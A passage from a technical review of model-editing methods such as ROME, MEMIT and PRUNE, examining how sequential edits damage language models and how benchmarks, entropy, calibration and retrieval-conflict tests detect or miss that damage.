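Here p(w) is the share of the pooled text made up of item w. A model that only repeats one word scores 0, and Gupta and colleagues give this behaviour as their typical example of a collapse. Random output would again score high.

One study applied 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, each to a fresh copy, and plotted the entropy of the generated text against the size of the weight change. The edits fell into two clusters, and the paper describes the suspicious one by its large weight changes. It does not report how many collapsed models an entropy cutoff alone would miss. Checking the size of the change also takes less compute, because it is known before the model generates any text.

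The search led them to the mismatch in ROME's code between the averaged key k\* and the key of the bare prompt. If k₀ is the bare prompt's key, the code computed

$$\Delta = \frac{v_* - Wk_0}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_0}\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$$

The edited matrix W + Δ still maps k₀ exactly to v\*, so a disabling edit can pass the test on its own prompt. The damage occurs when the denominator, which measures the overlap between two different keys, is close to zero. For an unrelated key whose overlap with C⁻¹k\* is 1, the edit shifts the layer's output by about a tenth of the intended change when the denominator is 9.60, GPT-2 XL's normal average, and by 25 times the intended change when it is 0.04, the average in the collapse cases.

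The fix is to use the same key throughout. The denominator then becomes (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*, a weighted sum of squares that is always positive. Gupta and colleagues tested this on 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, using the averaged key in r-ROME and the bare prompt's key in p-ROME. The scores are percentages for edit success, generalization and locality.

| Version | 5,000 single edits | The same edits in sequence |
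|---|---|---|
| Original code | 99.9, 96.3, 75.8 | 62.4, 59.1, 52.1 |
| r-ROME | 99.7, 99.1, 80.6 | 97.9, 96.2, 59.5 |
| p-ROME | 99.9, 97.0, 80.0 | 99.9, 94.1, 52.6 |

With the original code, the edited model ended up scoring not far above chance when choosing between the two candidate answers. With r-ROME, the weight changes grew smoothly and the model no longer collapsed suddenly, although Gupta and colleagues note that the gradual decline continues at scale.

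r-ROME's high average edit success doesn't show whether it can write the facts that used to cause collapse. Yang and colleagues found 85 of these among 21,919 edits to GPT-J, so a random sample of 5,000 would include about 19. r-ROME could fail on all 19 and still have an edit success of 99.6%.

Late in the sequence of edits, p-ROME preserved GPT-J's scores on the four GLUE tasks better than r-ROME did, even though p-ROME's locality was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The n-gram entropy of r-ROME's output also varied more. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the random prefixes r-ROME uses to average its key add noise. On GPT-2 XL, r-ROME did better on the tasks, so the experiments do not show which key is safer.

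### Loops, random characters and empty output

Li and colleagues use the term "muting effect" for the empty strings and random characters that their models produced after 10,000 edits. They also apply it to Llama 2 after ten KN edits, although that model still produced plenty of text, mostly repetitions of "in the English". The term therefore covers several kinds of failed output, which have very different entropies.

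| Output, about 100 words where there is any | Entropy of word pairs | Probe likely to reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| One word repeated | 0 bits | N-gram or vocabulary entropy |
| A three-word loop | 1.6 bits | N-gram or vocabulary entropy |
| A 50-word passage written twice | 5.6 bits | A search for long repeated passages |
| Random words | About 6.6 bits | Perplexity, or any task with generated answers |
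| Nothing | Undefined | A count of empty outputs |
| Fluent text with a wrong answer | Same as for good prose | A benchmark such as GSM8K |

Random characters can score almost anywhere on this scale. If the program splits text at spaces, an unbroken string of symbols counts as one word and contains no word pairs. If spaces separate the symbols and there are only five kinds, at most 25 different pairs are possible, so H₂ cannot exceed about 4.6 bits.

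Evaluations need an explicit rule for scoring empty outputs. Suppose 30 of 100 outputs are empty and the other 70 have an average entropy of 6.2 bits. Counting the empty outputs as zero gives an average of 4.3 bits. Leaving them out gives 6.2, and the model appears undamaged although it failed to answer 30 prompts. Reporting the average output length and the number of empty outputs beside the entropy would reveal these failures.

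Repetition scores don't detect wrong answers in fluent text. Li and colleagues show how Llama 2 answered one GSM8K problem at several stages of editing. In the problem, a program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in its second and 30% fewer than that in its third, for a total of 366. The unedited model solved the problem. After 50 ROME edits, the model restated the problem in good English, multiplied 3 by 3 and answered 9. After 50 MEMIT edits, it worked out the monthly figures correctly but left the first month out of the total and answered 306.

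The ROME answer fits a wider decline, since the model's GSM8K accuracy had fallen from 14.4% to 4.2%. The MEMIT answer doesn't, because that model's accuracy was 15.1%, slightly higher than before editing. Its wrong answer was probably one of the many small changes in both directions that editing causes. Sample texts can show what kind of failure occurred, but they are poor evidence of how often it happens.

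### What human readers noticed

Meng and colleagues also asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, using 50 facts. The volunteers were 1.8 times as likely to pick ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to pick it as more fluent. Leaving ties aside, about 57% of the fluency judgments favoured fine-tuning.

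On GPT-2 XL, the two editors have almost identical n-gram entropies, 621.9 for ROME and 621.4 for constrained fine-tuning. Meng and colleagues concluded that ROME causes some loss of fluency that their other measures do not capture. This is plausible, because text can be clumsy or incoherent without repeating itself. But the preference for text from constrained fine-tuning was mild, and distinguishing a 57 to 43 split from an even one at the usual 95% level would take about 230 independent comparisons.

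The volunteers compared two edited models, so their ratings cannot show how much fluency either had lost. Measuring that loss would require readers to compare each edited model with the original, without knowing which was which, on prompts unrelated to the edits.

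## What can be lost while MMLU stays the same

An MMLU question comes with only its answer options. In many applications, a retrieval program also adds documents to the prompt, which can contradict what the model learned in training. Anand tested whether editing changes how a model resolves such conflicts about unedited facts, and found large changes in models whose MMLU scores had hardly changed. The study is a single-author preprint, but it includes more controls than most work on editing, and Anand reports the ones that failed.

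### Memory against a supplied passage

For each question q, Anand takes the answer that the unedited model gives with no passage, y_mem, and a competing answer, y_alt. A passage c then goes into the prompt, and the measure is the difference between two log-probabilities:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

Suppose the question is who painted *Guernica*, and a passage credits Dalí. If the model gives "Dalí" a probability of 0.02 and "Picasso" 0.6, M is ln(0.02/0.6), or −3.4. If editing changes these to 0.1 and 0.3, M rises to −1.1. "Picasso" is still the more likely answer, but by 3 to 1 instead of 30 to 1.

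Each question appears with four kinds of passage.

| Passage | Answer in the passage | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Remembered | Remembered |
| Presents a genuine update | Competing | Competing |
| Makes a plain false claim | Competing | Remembered |
| Makes a false claim on unsupported authority | Competing | Remembered |

The agreeing passage and the plain false claim differ only in the answer. Comparing them shows whether the model follows the passage or just favours one of the two names. Anand then orients M so that a higher value always means more support for the answer in the passage, and calls the result A.

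The three conflicting passages differ only in framing, so the "better response" depends on how a passage presents its claim. A real document can present a false claim as an update, and a model that believed it would score as correct on this test.

The test facts share no subject with the edits. They are the 174 of 500 candidates that the unedited Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered confidently and correctly under three prompt templates. Because the facts were selected this way, almost any change to the model is likely to look harmful on them. Adding random noise to the weights is a useful comparison because it is subject to the same bias.

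### Spread and the risk–coverage curve

The average of A can hide most of the change. In a pilot with 1,000 LoRA edits, A fell by 2.70 on average for plain false claims, but the median fall was 6.06, and A rose sharply for some facts. The standard deviation of A dropped from 12.08 to 5.56. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to odds of about 180,000 to 1 and 260 to 1.

A smaller spread is not harmful in itself. Halving every A would change neither the decisions nor their ranking by confidence. Anand therefore also measured whether decisions with large positive or negative values of A still tend to be correct.

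A system could answer only when the model strongly favours one candidate. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its risk is the error rate on those questions. Sorting the decisions by the size of A and computing the risk at each level of coverage gives a curve. The area under this curve (AURC) is roughly the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

With four decisions and one error, accuracy is 75% whichever one is wrong. If the wrong decision is the least confident, the risk is 0, 0, 0 and 1/4 as coverage grows from one decision to four, and the average is 0.06. If it is the most confident, the risk is 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the average is 0.52.

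### Results after 1,000 edits

The table shows the spread of A for plain false claims as a share of its value before editing. "Matched noise" is random noise scaled to the size of an editor's weight change in each layer.

| Treatment of Qwen | MMLU | Spread of A | Rise in AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6275 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Matched noise | 0.6250 | 0.978 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 0.6275 | 0.640 | 0.107 |
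| MEMIT | 0.6050 | 0.622 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 0.6100 | 0.460 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.2750 | 0.534 | 0.164 |

Gentle LoRA left the MMLU score unchanged to four decimal places, but the spread fell by 36% and AURC rose about 20 times as much as with matched noise. AlphaEdit's result has the simpler explanation that the model had collapsed.

Gentle LoRA and MEMIT increased AURC by similar amounts but moved the answers in opposite directions. The median A fell by 8.47 with gentle LoRA, towards the remembered answer, and rose by 1.69 with MEMIT, towards the passage. If an evaluation only counted how often the model followed a passage, the two editors might appear to have opposite problems.

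The rise for gentle LoRA also appeared on facts that shared no subjects or relations with the edits (0.118), on paraphrased questions (0.135) and on ZsRE (0.074), though only 66 ZsRE facts passed the filter. The rise for matched noise stayed below 0.002 in all three tests.

Anand also saved MEMIT's changes to five layers and applied subsets of them to the original model. Applying any single layer's change left the spread within 3% of its original value, so testing the layers one at a time would have made the edits look harmless. Removing one layer's change from the full set recovered only about half of the loss.

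### Which controls failed

| Control | What it tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | Whether the measurement drifts by itself | No drift |
| Matched noise | Whether any weight change of that size has the effect | Very little effect on Qwen; failed for aggressive LoRA on Mistral |
| Noise at five strengths | Whether general damage explains the effect | Less harm than the editors at similar MMLU scores |
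| Shuffled targets | Whether the effect depends on which answers the edits write | Reproduced the effect of aggressive LoRA at 100 edits; failed at 1,000 |
| Reordered edits | Whether the result depends on edit order | Stable on Qwen, unstable on Mistral |
| Temperature matching | Whether a uniform change in confidence explains the effect | No result reported |

After 100 edits with aggressive LoRA, the spread shrank to almost the same level whether the targets were matched to the right facts or shuffled, with ratios of 0.45 and 0.49. Anand concluded that the fine-tuning procedure caused the shrinkage regardless of which facts it wrote, and removed aggressive LoRA from the main results. The cause matters for explaining the effect, but someone who used those settings would have a damaged model either way.

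At 1,000 edits, shuffled targets damaged the model so badly that they no longer served as a control. The list of tested models includes no shuffled run for gentle LoRA, so the main result could also lack a usable control.

Matched noise was not a useful comparison for aggressive LoRA on Mistral-7B-Instruct, because aggressive LoRA changed the weights so much that noise of the same size also destroyed the model. With gentle LoRA, AURC on Mistral rose by 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149 in three runs that differed only in the order of the same 1,000 edits. All three increases are well above the matched noise, but they vary too much to give a reliable estimate of the effect's size. On Qwen, MEMIT raised AURC by 0.102 and 0.107 in two edit orders. Gentle LoRA raised it by 0.107 but was run in only one order, so its variation across orders on Qwen is unknown.

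The missing temperature result is less serious, because a uniform rescaling of A could not explain the rise in AURC. Such a rescaling keeps the decisions in the same order, which leaves AURC unchanged. Raising the temperature could still shrink the spread, since it brings a model's probabilities closer together.

### Sampling error in MMLU and the rise in perplexity

The identical MMLU scores of the original and gentle LoRA models don't rule out a small loss in accuracy. If the sample held only 400 questions, as the scores suggest, each model answered 251 correctly, with a 95% margin of error of 4.7 points. Comparing the models' answers question by question could narrow the margin on the difference. For example, if the edited model lost 16 correct answers and gained 16 others, the margin would be about 2.8 points, and a true loss of two points would still be possible. The exact match also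 seems to be partly luck, because scores varied in other runs. After 100 edits, aggressive LoRA scored 0.6650 with one edit order and 0.6050 with another, a difference of 24 questions. The weakest noise in the sweep raised the score to 0.6450.

However, a two-point loss would not explain the result. Noise that lowered the model's MMLU score by about 6 points left the spread at about 99% of its original value, judging by the difference from MEMIT that Anand reports.

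Perplexity is a bigger problem for gentle LoRA, because it almost tripled. The strongest noise raised perplexity by slightly less and increased AURC by 0.088, which is 82% of gentle LoRA's rise. The remaining difference of 0.019 could be chance, since reordering the edits changed aggressive LoRA's result by 0.020. At equal MMLU, gentle LoRA is far more harmful than noise, but at roughly equal perplexity it may not be. The experiment shows that the model changed in a way MMLU did not detect, but not that this change was separate from every other kind of damage.

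MEMIT provides better evidence for that stronger claim. Anand compared it with noise that did more damage on both probes, with a lower MMLU score (0.565 against 0.605) and a higher perplexity (12.44 against 11.49). MEMIT still reduced the spread much more. For plain false claims, the difference in the spread ratio was 0.366, with a 95% interval from 0.276 to 0.452. The intervals also excluded zero for genuine updates and for claims on unsupported authority, but not for passages that agreed with memory. The damage measured by MMLU and perplexity therefore doesn't account for MEMIT's effect, although MEMIT's MMLU score did not stay exactly the same.

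### Answers with retrieved documents

Comparing two fixed answers doesn't show what the model would write. Anand therefore built a collection with a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each fact, plus 600 unrelated documents. A search program retrieved three documents per question, and every model received the same three.

| Model | Accuracy with retrieved documents |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.592 |
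| Gentle LoRA, 1,000 edits | 0.471 |
| MEMIT, 1,000 edits | 0.454 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,000 edits | 0.029 |

These values fit a test of 174 questions, with 103 correct answers before editing and 82 after gentle LoRA. Under McNemar's test, a net loss of 21 is unlikely to be chance unless more than about 100 of the 174 answers changed, so the loss is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The test probably overstates the loss in ordinary use, because all three competing documents came up for every question and most real searches would return fewer contradictions.

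Anand reports that the rise in AURC correctly ranked five models from two editors by their accuracy in this test. This did not hold for gentle LoRA and MEMIT, since gentle LoRA had the larger rise in AURC but also the higher accuracy. Both differences are tiny, so AURC may still separate badly damaged models from intact ones.

The size of A after editing was less useful for predicting individual errors. Anand scored the predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For gentle LoRA, the size of A scored 0.701, compared with 0.523 for the model's confidence before editing. For MEMIT, it scored 0.513, compared with 0.603 for confidence before editing.

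### Calibration after editing

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Among answers that it gives a probability of about 0.8, about 80% should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups by probability, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

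Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, also used a miscalibration score that replaces the absolute gap with conf(b) − acc(b). Summed over the groups, this equals average confidence minus accuracy, so a negative score means underconfidence.

The study tested ROME, MEND and IKE on ten models. IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The old answer counted as correct before editing, and the new answer counted as correct afterward. The table gives results for Llama 3.2 3B on paraphrased prompts built from Wikidata facts. The average confidence can be calculated from the accuracy and the miscalibration score.

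| Method | Accuracy | Average confidence | Miscalibration score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.094 | −0.031 | 0.038 |
| MEND | 0.382 | 0.369 | −0.013 | 0.036 |
| ROME | 0.673 | 0.516 | −0.157 | 0.157 |
| IKE | 0.846 | 0.688 | −0.158 | 0.160 |

ROME raised accuracy by 55 points but confidence by only 42. Hasegawa and colleagues found a similar shift towards underconfidence in most cases where editing succeeded. They suggest that an edit succeeds once the new answer is more probable than the alternatives, even if the model's confidence is still well below its accuracy. A system that refers low-confidence answers to a person would then refer many correct ones.

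These results do not establish that editing damages calibration in general. IKE produced the same underconfidence as ROME without changing the weights, so weight changes are not needed to explain it. The test also covers only edited facts. Both versions of Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.000 on both datasets before editing, which suggests a fault in the prompt or the scoring. A model with no correct answers cannot be underconfident, so a shift toward underconfidence was almost inevitable once some answers became correct.

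Models tuned on human feedback tended to be more overconfident before editing, which partly offset the shift. After ROME edits, the tuned model was closer to neutral than its base version in all five pairs on the paraphrased Wikidata prompts. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) takes a more direct approach with SoftEdit, which edits a model using the uncertainty in several people's answers instead of writing in a single answer.

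Anand's measurements on MMLU are closer to a test of general calibration, because the questions were not about the edits. On these questions, a lower ECE did not indicate a better model. The AlphaEdit model whose accuracy had fallen to 27.5% had an ECE of 0.273, slightly better than the original's 0.296. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence fell from about 92% to 55% along with accuracy, leaving a similar gap between the two. Aggressive LoRA also lowered ECE, to 0.266, but increased AURC more than gentle LoRA or MEMIT did.

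### Safety benchmarks

Li and colleagues used two safety benchmarks that don't require the model to write anything. TruthfulQA has 817 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. ToxiGen tests whether the model recognizes hateful statements by having it choose between two labels. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for Llama 2 7B after ROME edits.

| Edits | MMLU | TruthfulQA | ToxiGen |
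|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 25.2 | 42.8 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 24.1 | 42.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 24.1 | 41.0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 27.3 | 49.8 |

After 100 edits, the model could no longer answer MMLU questions, yet both safety scores were higher than before editing. Such gains probably come from disruption of the model, as Li and colleagues suspected. They scored MMLU on generated answers but scored the safety tests by likelihood, so a ruined model still scores near chance on the safety tests.

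On ToxiGen, Llama 2 edited with KN, which had already lost its MMLU ability, scored either 43.33% or 56.67% at most checkpoints, and the same two scores recur for other ruined models. They add up to 100%, as they would if a model gave every item one label at some checkpoints and the other label at the rest. The unedited Llama 2 scored 42.8%, below both values, so its score was no evidence that it could recognize hateful statements before editing.

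The published safety scores for PMET on Llama 2 also probably contain a copying error. From 1 to 100 edits, they match ROME's to within 0.0001. At 100 edits, PMET had left the MMLU score intact and ROME had reduced it to almost zero, so the two edited models are unlikely to have matched on both safety tests. PMET's apparent gain at 100 edits should not count as a separate example.

Li and colleagues conclude that a few dozen edits can compromise safety, including resistance to malicious prompts. Their tests provide little support for the claim about malicious prompts, because neither checks whether a model refuses a harmful request. Some of the losses on TruthfulQA look real. Mistral-7B-Instruct's score fell from 39.2% to 26.4% after 50 ROME edits, but its MMLU score also fell, from 53.5% to 41.2%, so this may be part of a general decline.

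After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama 2 fell from 30.2% to 24.7% on TruthfulQA, a loss of 45 questions. Its MMLU score was 45.2% before editing, 47.2% after one edit and 44.9% after 100, so it lost 0.3 points relative to the unedited model and 2.3 relative to the model with one edit. The base version kept most of its MMLU score but fell to 19.2% on TruthfulQA, which is below the 23.5% that several ruined models scored and unlikely to result from random guessing. The edits were falsehoods from CounterFact, and writing 100 of them into a model may have made other false statements more probable too. Repeating the experiment with true edits would test this.

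## How the choice of probe changes the number of tolerated edits

Papers on editing often report how many edits a model can take before its general capability declines. Li and colleagues, for example, concluded that most editors are safe for a few dozen edits at most. This number depends on the probe, how much loss the researcher accepts, and how often they test the model.

### Defining the count

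Let s(0) be the score before editing, and let n₁, n₂ and so on be the numbers of edits at which a researcher tests the model. For a margin m, the number of tolerated edits is

$$T = \max\{\,n_j : s(n_i) \ge (1-m)\,s(0)\ \text{for every } i \le j\,\}$$

The score must pass at every checkpoint up to the number of tolerated edits, so a score that passes by chance after a failure does not raise that number. For perplexity, where lower is better, the inequality is reversed.

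Changing only the margin, the largest drop in score allowed, can change the number of tolerated edits tenfold. When Li and colleagues applied MEMIT edits to Llama 2 7B, its BBH score fell from 40.0% before editing to 39.6% after 10 edits, 39.4% after 20, 39.3% after 50, 37.7% after 100 and zero by 500. A margin of 1% of the unedited score gives 10 tolerated edits, 5% gives 50 and 10% gives 100.

The spacing of the checkpoints adds more uncertainty. With tests at 50 and 100 edits, a reported count of 50 could mean a true count anywhere from 50 to 99. Li and colleagues had a good reason to test rarely, since generating answers for MMLU, GSM8K and CommonsenseQA took 134 minutes per model even with a fast inference program, while making 100 ROME edits took about 17 minutes. If scores only fall as edits accumulate, a researcher can repeatedly halve the interval instead of testing after every edit.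 Testing at 75 edits, then at 62 or 87, and so on, finds the exact count in at most six more tests.

A 5% margin can mean either 5 percentage points or 5% of the original score. Liu and colleagues found that 500 edits with ManiEdit lowered MMLU accuracy from 70.4% to 64.9%, a drop of 5.5 points, or 7.8% of the original score. Accuracy on the inference test MNLI fell from 82.8% to 77.4%, a drop of 5.4 points, or 6.5%. Accuracy on RTE rose slightly, from 81.2% to 81.9%. With a 5% margin of either kind, the edited model passes on RTE and fails on the other two tests. With a 6% margin, it passes all three if the margin is in points, but only RTE if the margin is relative.

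Retention, the rescaled score used earlier for the knowledge benchmarks, corrects for guessing and equals (after − chance) / (before − chance). Llama 2 scores 78.5% on PIQA, where guessing scores 50%, so a 5% relative fall in the raw score lowers retention by 14%. On LAMBADA, where guessing scores almost 0%, the same relative fall lowers retention by 5%. The counts below allow a 5% relative fall in the raw score, because most papers compare raw scores.

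### Llama 2 after 107 ordinary edits

After removing the HardCF cases, Yang and colleagues applied 107 ordinary CounterFact edits to Llama 2 7B in succession and then ran their six tasks. The scores are percentages.

| Task | Chance | Unedited | After ROME | After MEMIT | Retention, ROME | Retention, MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 50 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 70.7 | 98 | 73 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 68.1 | 67.3 | 49.2 | 99 | 72 |
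| HellaSwag | 25 | 57.1 | 56.6 | 47.5 | 99 | 70 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0 | 20.4 | 18.9 | 6.9 | 93 | 34 |
| MMLU, four subjects | 25 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 28.3 | 99 | 28 |
| Natural Questions | 0 | 18.6 | 17.3 | 1.2 | 93 | 6 |

On ordinary edits, MEMIT removed more than a quarter of the measured ability on every task and nearly all of it on Natural Questions. Yang and colleagues wrote that both MEMIT and ROME "preserve the models' capabilities" on such edits and that ROME had particularly little effect, but this is a fair description only of ROME.

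With MEMIT, perplexity rose from 37.25 to 99.8, about a tenth of the collapse threshold of 1,000. MEMIT therefore tolerates at least 107 edits by that threshold, but fewer than 107 if the limit is a 5% drop on any of the six tasks. Yang and colleagues may have been comparing these results with those for the hard cases, which make the ordinary edits look mild because MEMIT raised perplexity to 68,500 and brought every task score close to chance.

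ROME stays within the 5% margin on four tasks but exceeds it on two, with losses of about 7% on Natural Questions and SQuAD 2.0. The loss on Natural Questions is only 1.3 percentage points. If Yang and colleagues used the usual set of 3,610 questions, that is 46 fewer correct answers, which could be due to chance.

The retention figure for MMLU is much less precise than the others, including the one for Natural Questions. The four MMLU subjects have 438 test questions between them, so the score of 28.3% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points. Retention is calculated by dividing by the 12 points between the unedited score and chance, which makes its margin of error about 35 points. The true retention could be close to zero or above 60%.

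Two very different models also score almost the same on the MMLU subset. After the same 107 edits with constrained fine-tuning, the model's perplexity was 2,170, well past the collapse threshold, and its LAMBADA accuracy was 0.02%. It still scored 27.7% on the MMLU subset, about three fewer correct answers than the MEMIT model, which correctly predicted the last word of almost half the LAMBADA passages.

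### Four benchmarks on the same edited models

Yang and colleagues ran the tasks only after the last edit, so their results show only whether the number of tolerated edits is above or below 107. Li and colleagues tested at up to eight points between 1 and 1,000 edits. They drew the edits from CounterFact with a fixed random seed to keep the comparison between editors fair, and wrote one fact per update even with MEMIT and PMET, which can write batches. The edited models generated their answers, so a model that wrote nothing readable scored zero.

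Applying the 5% margin to their results for the two base models gives these counts:

| Model and editor | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, KN | Under 10 | Under 10 | Under 10 | Under 10 |
| Llama 2 7B, ROME | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama 2 7B, PMET | 1,000 or more | 500 | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more |
| Llama 2 7B, MEND | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more | 1,000 or more |
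| Mistral 7B, KN | 10 | Under 10 | 10 | Under 10 |
| Mistral 7B, ROME | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B, MEMIT | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Mistral 7B, PMET | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The benchmarks often agree, partly because the checkpoints are far apart, but the agreement can be fragile. After 20 edits with ROME, Llama 2 answered 687 of the 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions correctly, compared with 723 before editing. One more wrong answer would have put it outside the margin and cut the number of tolerated edits from 20 to 10.

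For MEMIT on Llama 2, the number of tolerated edits depends on the benchmark. After 100 edits, the model had lost 3.5% of its score on MMLU, 6% on BBH, 9% on CommonsenseQA and 32% on GSM8K. Testing only MMLU would therefore give 100 tolerated edits, while testing any one of the other three would give 50. Applying the margin to retention instead gives 50 for MMLU too, because MMLU retention fell by 7.6%. By this measure, the model still lost about four times as much on GSM8K as on MMLU, even though both benchmarks give the same number of tolerated edits.

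PMET on Mistral is a more extreme case. After 10 edits, MMLU accuracy had gone from 62.3% to 62.0% and GSM8K had risen slightly, but the CommonsenseQA score had dropped by 45%, from 69.5% to 37.9%. After 20 edits, all four scores were zero, and only CommonsenseQA had clearly dropped beforehand. The model was still solving 41% of the GSM8K problems after 10 edits, so it had probably not lost its ability to reason. It may instead have stopped giving readable answers to many CommonsenseQA questions. Counting the readable answers would show whether this happened.

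### Real losses and important losses

MEMIT's 3.5% loss on MMLU is a drop of 1.6 points. Li and colleagues used 14,079 MMLU questions, so the 95% margin on the difference is about 1.2 points, even treating the two runs as independent samples. The drop is larger than that margin, so it is probably not due to chance, but many users would accept it.

PMET's failure on GSM8K after 1,000 edits is the opposite case. Llama 2 solved 174 problems, compared with 190 before editing, a loss of 8%. But it solved 202 after a single ROME edit and 211 after 1,000 MEND edits. Changes of 10 or 20 problems in either direction seem to be ordinary variation for this model, so PMET's count of 500 tolerated edits may be too low.

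At a score this low, a 5% loss is only about 9 problems. If d answers change between the two runs, the 95% margin of error on the net change is about 1.96√d problems. Even if gains and losses cancelled exactly, the researcher could rule out a 5% loss only if no more than about two dozen answers had changed. A small relative loss is much easier to detect in a model that starts with a higher score. Llama 3.1 8B started at 77.9% in Chen and colleagues' medical editing study, so a 5% loss would be 51 problems, and the researcher could rule it out with nearly 700 changed answers if gains and losses again cancelled.

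The acceptable loss depends on the model's purpose. Losing a third of its arithmetic ability may not matter for a model that sorts film reviews, but it would matter a great deal for a maths tutor. If a paper reports a confidence interval for the loss and a margin chosen before the experiment, readers can apply their own standard.

### Errors in the published scores

Counts taken from published tables can also be wrong because the tables contain mistakes. Li and colleagues' ROME scores for the chat and base versions of Llama 2 match to within 0.25 points in all 24 comparisons, even though the unedited chat model scored 20.3% on GSM8K and the unedited base model 14.4%. The base model was probably edited and tested twice. If the scores were correct, a single ROME edit would have lowered the chat model's GSM8K score by a quarter, and the number of tolerated edits would be zero. PMET's scores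 for the two versions match almost as closely.

These duplicates weaken the finding that instruction-tuned models decline more slowly, and the remaining evidence is mixed. After 100 MEMIT edits, the chat version of Llama 2 had lost 9% on GSM8K, compared with 32% for the base version. But after the same number of edits, the instruction-tuned Mistral scored zero on MMLU, while the base Mistral scored 24.6%.

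In PMET's results for the instruction-tuned Mistral, the BBH and CommonsenseQA columns appear to be swapped. After one edit, BBH seems to rise from 46.7% to 66.6% while CommonsenseQA falls from 66.0% to 46.6%.

The results for GRACE, which stores edits in an added module, are also doubtful. Ten of its twelve scores for Llama 2 at 10, 20 and 50 edits differ from ROME's by an exact whole number of percentage points. Separate measurements would almost never produce that pattern. Another GRACE score, 88.6% on GSM8K, is not credible for this model. The GRACE runs should be repeated before anyone relies on these scores.

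### PRUNE and a GSM8K test with hints

A third set of results comes from Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. They looked for the cause of capability loss in the singular values of the edited matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The ratio of the largest to the smallest is the condition number:

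$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

When a layer's matrix has a high condition number, a small change to the matrix can require a large change in a key for the layer to return the same value as before. Ma and colleagues found that the condition number rose as edits accumulated, mainly because the largest singular value grew. For MEMIT on Llama 2, the largest singular value of the summed updates rose from 23 after 100 edits to 935 after 200.

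Their remedy, PRUNE, leaves the original matrix alone and shrinks the largest singular values of the summed updates. Any value σ̂ above the original matrix's largest, σ_max, becomes

$$F(\hat\sigma) = \log_\alpha \hat\sigma - \log_\alpha \sigma_{\max} + \sigma_{\max}$$

If σ_max were 10 and α were e, a value of 935 would become 14.5. Values below 10 would stay as they were.

After 100 ZsRE edits with MEMIT, Llama 2's scores on the four tasks had fallen almost to zero, but with PRUNE they stayed close to the unedited model's. PRUNE helped MEND much less, extending its useful range from about 10 edits to 20. These results support the idea that large singular values do harm, but they don't isolate the effect of the condition number, because PRUNE also makes the total update smaller. Scaling the whole update down uniformly to the same size would be a useful control.

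Ma and colleagues also edited conceptual knowledge, changing the definition of a concept instead of a fact about one subject. The table gives some results for ROME on Llama 2, in per cent.

| Editor | Edits | GSM8K with hint | Natural Questions with passage | RTE | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 20 | 75.1 | 6.5 | 24.7 | 49.2 |
| ROME | 100 | 12.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 28.3 |
| ROME | 200 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
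| ROME with PRUNE | 20 | 89.4 | 23.4 | 63.5 | 75.7 |
| ROME with PRUNE | 100 | 90.8 | 21.5 | 53.2 | 46.2 |
| ROME with PRUNE | 200 | 72.9 | 22.2 | 46.2 | 35.8 |

In Ma and colleagues' test, Llama 2 solved 90.8% of the GSM8K problems after 100 edits with PRUNE. In Li and colleagues' test, the unedited model solved 14.4%, even with eight worked examples in the prompt. Editing definitions cannot have taught the model arithmetic, so the "hint" in Ma and colleagues' prompt, which Gu and colleagues also use, almost certainly contains the worked solution. Two papers can therefore both report tolerated edits "on GSM8K" while measuring different abilities.

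This easier test also misses damage. After 20 ROME edits, the model still solved 75% of the problems when given a hint, but its RTE score was 24.7%, about half of what guessing would give. By 100 edits with PRUNE, the RTE score was close to guessing while the GSM8K score was at its highest, and fewer than half of the edits had succeeded.

### Opposite results for the same editor

Different probes cannot explain all the differences between the three studies. These are their results for Llama 2 7B after about 100 edits, one fact at a time:

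| Editor | Li and colleagues, CounterFact | Yang and colleagues, ordinary CounterFact edits | Ma and colleagues, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | MMLU at 0.1%, BBH and CommonsenseQA at zero | Retention of 93% or more on all six tasks | Stable up to 50 edits, clear decline beyond 100 |
| MEMIT | 3.5% loss on MMLU, 32% on GSM8K | Retention of 6% to 73% | Close to zero |
| MEND | No clear loss, even after 1,000 edits | Close to chance on every task | Large losses after 10 to 20 edits |

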